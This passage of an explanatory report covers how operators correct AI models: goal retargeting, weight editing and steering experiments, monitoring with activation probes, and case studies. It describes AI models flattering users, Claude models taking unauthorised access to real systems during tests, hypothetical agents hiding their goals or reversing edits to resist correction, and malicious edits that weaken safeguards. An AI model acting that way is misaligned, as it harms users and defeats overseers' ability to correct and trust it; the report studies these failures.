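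Whether retargeting works therefore depends on the kind of shortcuts training produces. Wentworth expects many shortcuts to depend more on the surroundings than on the goal, just as a map of a maze is useful wherever the cheese is. A good search also breaks a problem into smaller ones and calls itself on each, so it has to work for many targets anyway. The editor would change only the overall goal, or "outermost call", and let the search set its own subgoals.

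Shah accepted that a network could plausibly work this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would then fail, but still expected real systems to be more specialised. The chess argument also matters less for correction than for competition between AI systems. An operator whose agent is pursuing a harmful goal would usually accept a slower agent with a better goal. But if the agent then needs retraining to recover its skill, the edit loses much of its cost advantage.

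Shah's other objection is that retargeting is useless without excellent interpretability tools, whereas some safety methods benefit even from poor ones. An operator gains nothing from finding only part of a goal, but in debate, where AI systems criticise each other's answers, a tool that reads only a few neurons might still reveal that one system is thinking about making a pathogen.

Commenters on *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025) resumed the argument, this time about people. One said that values are spread messily across a mind, so giving it a precise new set might be as hard as building a new mind. With a century of research, the commenter thought, one might edit a person to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but their old habits and principles would then take over again. Another replied that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, so an edit that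 started such planning and kept it from stopping would by itself redirect much of a person's ability.

After several hours of thought, the first commenter became somewhat more optimistic about redirecting a mind towards well-defined research problems, though with a large loss of efficiency. The reply is somewhat persuasive for language models too, since they readily plan for whatever goal a user describes. But it doesn't show that anyone could keep such a goal from changing.

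### Experiments on goals and planning

The most direct test so far is *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025). Its agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps to play Craftax, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft. The agent has to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, and it can do many tasks only after completing others. This seemed likely to encourage a general ability to plan.

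The study first looked for goals in the activations, using probes that predicted, for example, which item the agent would gather next. These probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game state, because the agent's surroundings and possessions often make the next task obvious. Adding the activation probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, for example only for killing cows or only for making torches, while discouraging large changes to the weights. The researcher then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, were enough for it to match the fine-tuned copy on the new task. Transplanting the weights for two tasks usually made the agent pursue both.

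These results suggest that a small change to the weights can change an agent's goal, and an operator who kept the old weights could easily undo it. However, each transplant required 50 million steps of fine-tuning to find the right weights, so it took no less computation than retraining. The study concludes that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, with no sign of a general search that could be pointed at any target. The new tasks were also things the agent had reason to do in the ordinary game. Larger agents built on language models may have learned about a much wider range of goals, but the study didn't test them.

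There is stronger evidence that networks plan at all. Some comes from the Sokoban agent described earlier. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) also found signs that Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network, looks ahead to later moves within a single pass through its layers. But that network has only ever had one goal, so its look-ahead may be useless for any other. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that some of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models represent a word before they write it. For instance, a feature for "accountant" leads the model to write "an" instead of "a" before the word. This ability increased with size in models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. It is planning, but its target is a word or idea in the text the model is about to write, which is very different from a goal that guides an agent for days.

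Wentworth's first assumption therefore has partial support. Networks represent concrete things that people can recognise, such as the cheese in the maze experiments, but it is much less clear that they have a usable concept of what a user intends. The second assumption has only weak support, since some networks plan, but none of these experiments found a general search with a target that an editor could replace.

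### Finding the right concept and keeping it

*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) points out that choosing a goal and finding its encoding inside the agent are separate problems, and both seem difficult. An activation pattern recorded while the agent watches a video about human flourishing might represent flourishing, a person saying the word, or a person saying it in a video. Byrnes suggests checking when the pattern is active and what it connects to. This is harder for a concept such as "I am being helpful". An agent that is only pretending to help may behave exactly like one that is trying to help, so the operator can't tell which moments to record.

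If true, the natural abstraction hypothesis would make concepts easier to find. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate it with a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly wipe out almost all information about the gas except its energy, its volume and the number of molecules, so any observer, human or not, would describe it with those quantities. They still treat retargeting the search as their median plan, but say they understand much less about how a network represents such concepts than about why the concepts arise. A commenter objected that ideas like love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and so may not be natural for an AI. If so, the hypothesis could hold for gases but fail for the goals people care about most.

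A correct edit can also become wrong if any part of the network keeps learning, because the meaning of a stored representation can change. Suppose the goal is stored as the direction $(1,0)$, and the agent prefers outcomes whose representations lie furthest along it. At first, "what the user wants" is at $(1,0)$ and "what the user will praise" is at $(0.6,0.8)$, so they score 1 and 0.6. If further training moves them to $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, they score 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent now favours praise even though the stored goal hasn't changed.

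A concept may also split as the agent learns more. It is unclear how "human flourishing" applies to people who want to become something no longer quite human, and the agent would have to settle the question. Wentworth expects developers to repeat the retargeting as a system trains. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, its operator would have to keep repeating it too.

### An agent that protects its goal

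An agent with the wrong goal may have a reason to resist correction. Byrnes argues that an agent that values human flourishing wouldn't alter itself to believe falsely that people were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its present values. A commenter noted that people often fail to avoid this kind of self-deception. If the argument is right, it also applies to a mistaken goal. An agent that wants to reach the end of the level would give a low score to a plan to make it want the coin instead, because it would judge the plan by how well it helped the agent reach the end.

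A capable agent might hide its goal from the operator's tools or try to reverse an edit to it. One suggested precaution is to run interpretability tools throughout training, so that developers see a bad goal before the agent can conceal it. Byrnes similarly hopes for a period when the agent understands the intended concept but can't yet undermine the people editing it. A deployed agent may already be past that period.

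The first edit could instead give the agent the goal of accepting correction, for example by letting a particular team shut it down and adjust it. This goal is simpler than human flourishing, and if the edit worked, later mistakes would be easier to fix. But the operator would have to identify sincere acceptance inside the network, and an agent that was only pretending would look the same from outside. Experiments have not yet shown that this problem can be overcome, since the agents in the maze and Craftax studies could not notice or resist an edit.

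## What do operators do when a deployed model goes wrong, and where do internal edits fit?

In published accounts of correcting a deployed model, developers mostly changed its instructions, restored an earlier version or altered its training. None of the accounts below mentions weight editing or steering as the correction. Developers who look inside their models usually do so to detect or explain a fault.

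### The flattering GPT‑4o update

OpenAI began releasing the flattering GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday the fault was clear. They changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, then began rolling back the update on Monday 28 April.

OpenAI could have caught the fault before launch, when some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the launch process included no test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

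OpenAI later added tests for flattery to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over such problems. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on their feedback. It said that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Neither account mentions the model's internal representations. A steering vector against flattery might have worked as a temporary fix, but the results of the rollback were much easier to predict because it restored a version that millions of people had already used.

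### The goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger habit that took OpenAI months to trace. The company's models were increasingly putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT‑5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT‑5.4.

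The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style of reply that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses written during training with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour responses containing creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions also rose in responses written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own responses as training examples can reinforce such a habit and spread it further.

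OpenAI first retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it measured the habit of mentioning goblins. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT‑5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins too. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

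OpenAI investigated the problem by counting words and comparing reward scores, and it mentions no work on internal representations. An internal edit corrects only the model it is applied to, so a fault in the training process can return in the next model. Editing GPT‑5.4, for example, wouldn't have prevented the problem in GPT‑5.5, which learned from training data that the edit would have left unchanged.

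### Unauthorised access by Claude

Interpretability did contribute to the investigation of a more serious case. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company's misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test the institute ran. The models were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so these weren't ordinary deployments.

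*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. By the end of August, Anthropic had changed some of its practices while its full analysis continued. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites both investigations as recent work by Anthropic's interpretability team. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written output may not reveal.

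### Has any developer edited a production model?

No developer in these accounts reports correcting a production model by weight editing or steering. This is weak evidence that none has, because the accounts are few and companies don't have to disclose how they change their models. Guide Labs promotes concept suppression as a way to correct Steerling-8B, but its published examples are demonstrations.

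The closest example from a leading developer comes from testing. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken its evaluation awareness, or recognition that it is being tested. This can make a test more realistic, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in normal use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) notes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, uses the same work as its motivating example. The steering helped Anthropic study the model, which is different from correcting the version that customers use.

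### Reading models to monitor them

Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could help within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text will probably miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT‑6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

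One way to read activations is to translate them into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to do this together:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{x}$$

The first copy turns an activation vector $x$ into a description, and the second rebuilds the vector from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, so the description has to carry much of the information in the vector. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

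Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's layered system for monitoring its internal agents. The first layer is activation probes, followed by a model that reviews what an agent did, then AI investigators, and finally people who respond.

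An imperfect reading of a model's internals is easier to tolerate in a monitor than in an edit. A false alarm from a probe wastes some of a reviewer's time, but changing the wrong direction in the weights alters the model for every user.

### AI agents that repair known failures

AI agents also rely mostly on training when they choose the repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures in small open models, including flattery, deception, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared the results. They could use any intervention except copying answers from a stronger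 model.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A rise from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. Closing 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 20%, and failing to improve on just one of them gives zero.

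The best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers had addressed. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them.

Chen and colleagues classified all 1,601 proposed methods, including those that didn't win. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, was the main technique in 56% of them, and preference optimization, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers, was the main technique in 28%. Activation steering appeared in 24%, always as an addition to training. Agents working on disguised harmful requests often combined fine-tuning with an edit to the direction that governs refusal.

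Steering contributed to the winning method for flattery in Qwen3.5-2B. The researchers repeated that search with fewer kinds of method allowed.

| Methods allowed | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

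In self-distillation, a model learns to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself. The winning method first steered the copy away from flattery, then trained the model to imitate it, so the finished model needed no steering. This is a promising use for an internal edit because the edit only has to produce better training examples, and ordinary training then changes the model. But each row in the table comes from a single search on one failure, so the size of steering's contribution is uncertain.

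The experiments also show that a correction can look better than it is. When agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. In a separate experiment on a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, but the resulting model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6.

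An early test on a much stronger model also relied on training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

Agents like these could shorten the work that follows a rollback, but they need a benchmark for the fault. OpenAI had no benchmark for flattery in its launch process, so the agents wouldn't have detected it in GPT‑4o.

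### Changing the code around the model

An operator can also correct an agent by changing its harness, the program that gives the model information and carries out its actions. If a customer-service agent sometimes approves refunds above a limit, a few lines of code can block those refunds whatever the model writes.

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, trained a separate model to write such patches. It reads a record of the agent's failed attempts and can add code at four points:

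1. Before the task starts, to set up the information the agent will need.
2. Before each decision, to add guidance or constraints.
3. Before each action, to correct or block it.
4. After each result, to help the agent recover if it is stuck.

The patches raised the average success rate of an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B from 44.3% to 53.6% across online shopping, simulated household tasks and database queries, without changing its weights. Patches also raised the fine-tuned agent's success rate from 59.2% to 64.2%, so combining patches with fine-tuning can work better than either alone. The method tests each patch by rerunning the batch of tasks that produced the failures, so gains on new tasks could be smaller. Badly chosen changes can also do harm; a fixed rule telling the agent to criticise and revise its own work lowered its reward on all three benchmarks.

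### Comparing the options

| Correction | Speed | Scope | Reversibility | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Hours or less; OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's on the day the fault became clear | Every conversation that uses the prompt, if the model follows it | Delete the instruction | Easy to read, but its effects need testing |
| Retrieval | Seconds to add a statement to an existing system | Questions for which the search finds the statement | Delete the statement | Easy to read; the search needs testing with varied questions |
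| Code around the model | As long as the code takes to write and test | Information and actions that pass through the code | Restore the old code | Good for fixed rules, using ordinary software tests |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT‑4o | The whole update, including its improvements | Reinstate the update | Good, because people have already used the old version |
| Fine-tuning | Minutes for a small model; days or more for a large one | Potentially any behaviour | Restore saved weights, losing later changes | Hard; needs broad tests for side effects |
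| Steering | Minutes to find a direction, often hours to tune it | A general habit, sometimes with others | Switch it off | Hard; one direction can have several effects |
| Weight editing | Seconds for many fact edits; about eight hours for Astra's repair of Qwen | A fact or habit, plus whatever shares the changed weights | Subtract a saved change; difficult without a record | Hard; needs tests of related and unrelated answers |

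OpenAI responded to the flattery with the quick, easily reversible options first and left changes to training for later. This order makes sense for most urgent faults. For wrong facts, retrieval is also usually more accurate than weight editing.

Internal edits are most useful when quicker fixes don't work well enough and suitable training data is scarce. The endless repetition in Qwen3.5-0.8B came fairly close to meeting these conditions, although brief fine-tuning was still a serious alternative.

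### Keeping track of edits

Later fine-tuning can erase a weight edit, so an operator who keeps training the model should keep a list of corrections with a test for each, and run all the tests after every round of training. Repairs made by fine-tuning may need the same testing, since Chen and colleagues didn't test whether theirs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Undoing an edit is fairly simple if the operator has saved it. Methods such as ROME add a matrix to the model's weights, so the operator can subtract the same matrix. Any later edits may still need retesting, because the software calculated them with the first edit in place.

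An edit is much harder to undo when the operator got the model from someone else and has neither the original weights nor a list of changes. The operator must first find out what changed. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* summarises recent detection methods that need only the edited model. DEED tests whether a particular fact results from an edit, KETI also identifies the type of edit, and Youssef and colleagues (2026) identify which weights changed.

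Like the reversal method described earlier, this one works on the strongest components of the edited matrix, but it doesn't delete them whole. Each component is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The method learns a gate between 0 and 1 for every number in these columns and rows, and multiplies the number by its gate. Suppose one component is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 3\\2 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

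and the unwanted edit depends on the second input, while an edit worth keeping depends on the first. A gate of 0 on the number 3 gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which removes the first edit and leaves the second alone. (The real method also rescales the result.) Deleting the whole component would have removed both.

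In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, completely removing the strongest components preserved the model's answers for only 21% of the edits that were meant to stay. The selective method preserved 74%, and a simpler baseline that re-edited the unwanted facts preserved 85%.

### Malicious edits and released copies

The same techniques can be used to make a model worse deliberately. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested edits that insert false information, introduce bias or weaken a model's safeguards. These edits often succeeded while largely preserving the model's general abilities, so an ordinary benchmark might not reveal them. A false fact can also affect answers to longer questions that depend on it.

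Anyone who deploys a model from an unfamiliar source should therefore check where the weights came from and, if possible, compare them with the original developer's copy. Any difference in the files means that someone has changed the model, but not necessarily that the change is harmful. Comparing the two models' answers can also help, because weight edits in Mao and colleagues' tests changed many unrelated answers.

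Only someone who holds the weights can edit them. A business that uses GPT‑6 Astra or Claude over the internet can change its own prompts, retrieval system and code, but has to rely on the developer to change the model itself. The developer can correct the model for all its customers at once.

Any user of an open-weight model can edit their own copy, but the developer can't recall or change copies that people have already downloaded. Takehi and colleagues released repaired weights for Qwen3.5-0.8B, but every existing copy of the original will keep repeating itself until its owner replaces or repairs it. Users can also refuse a correction or reverse it. The developer therefore needs to find dangerous faults before releasing the weights.
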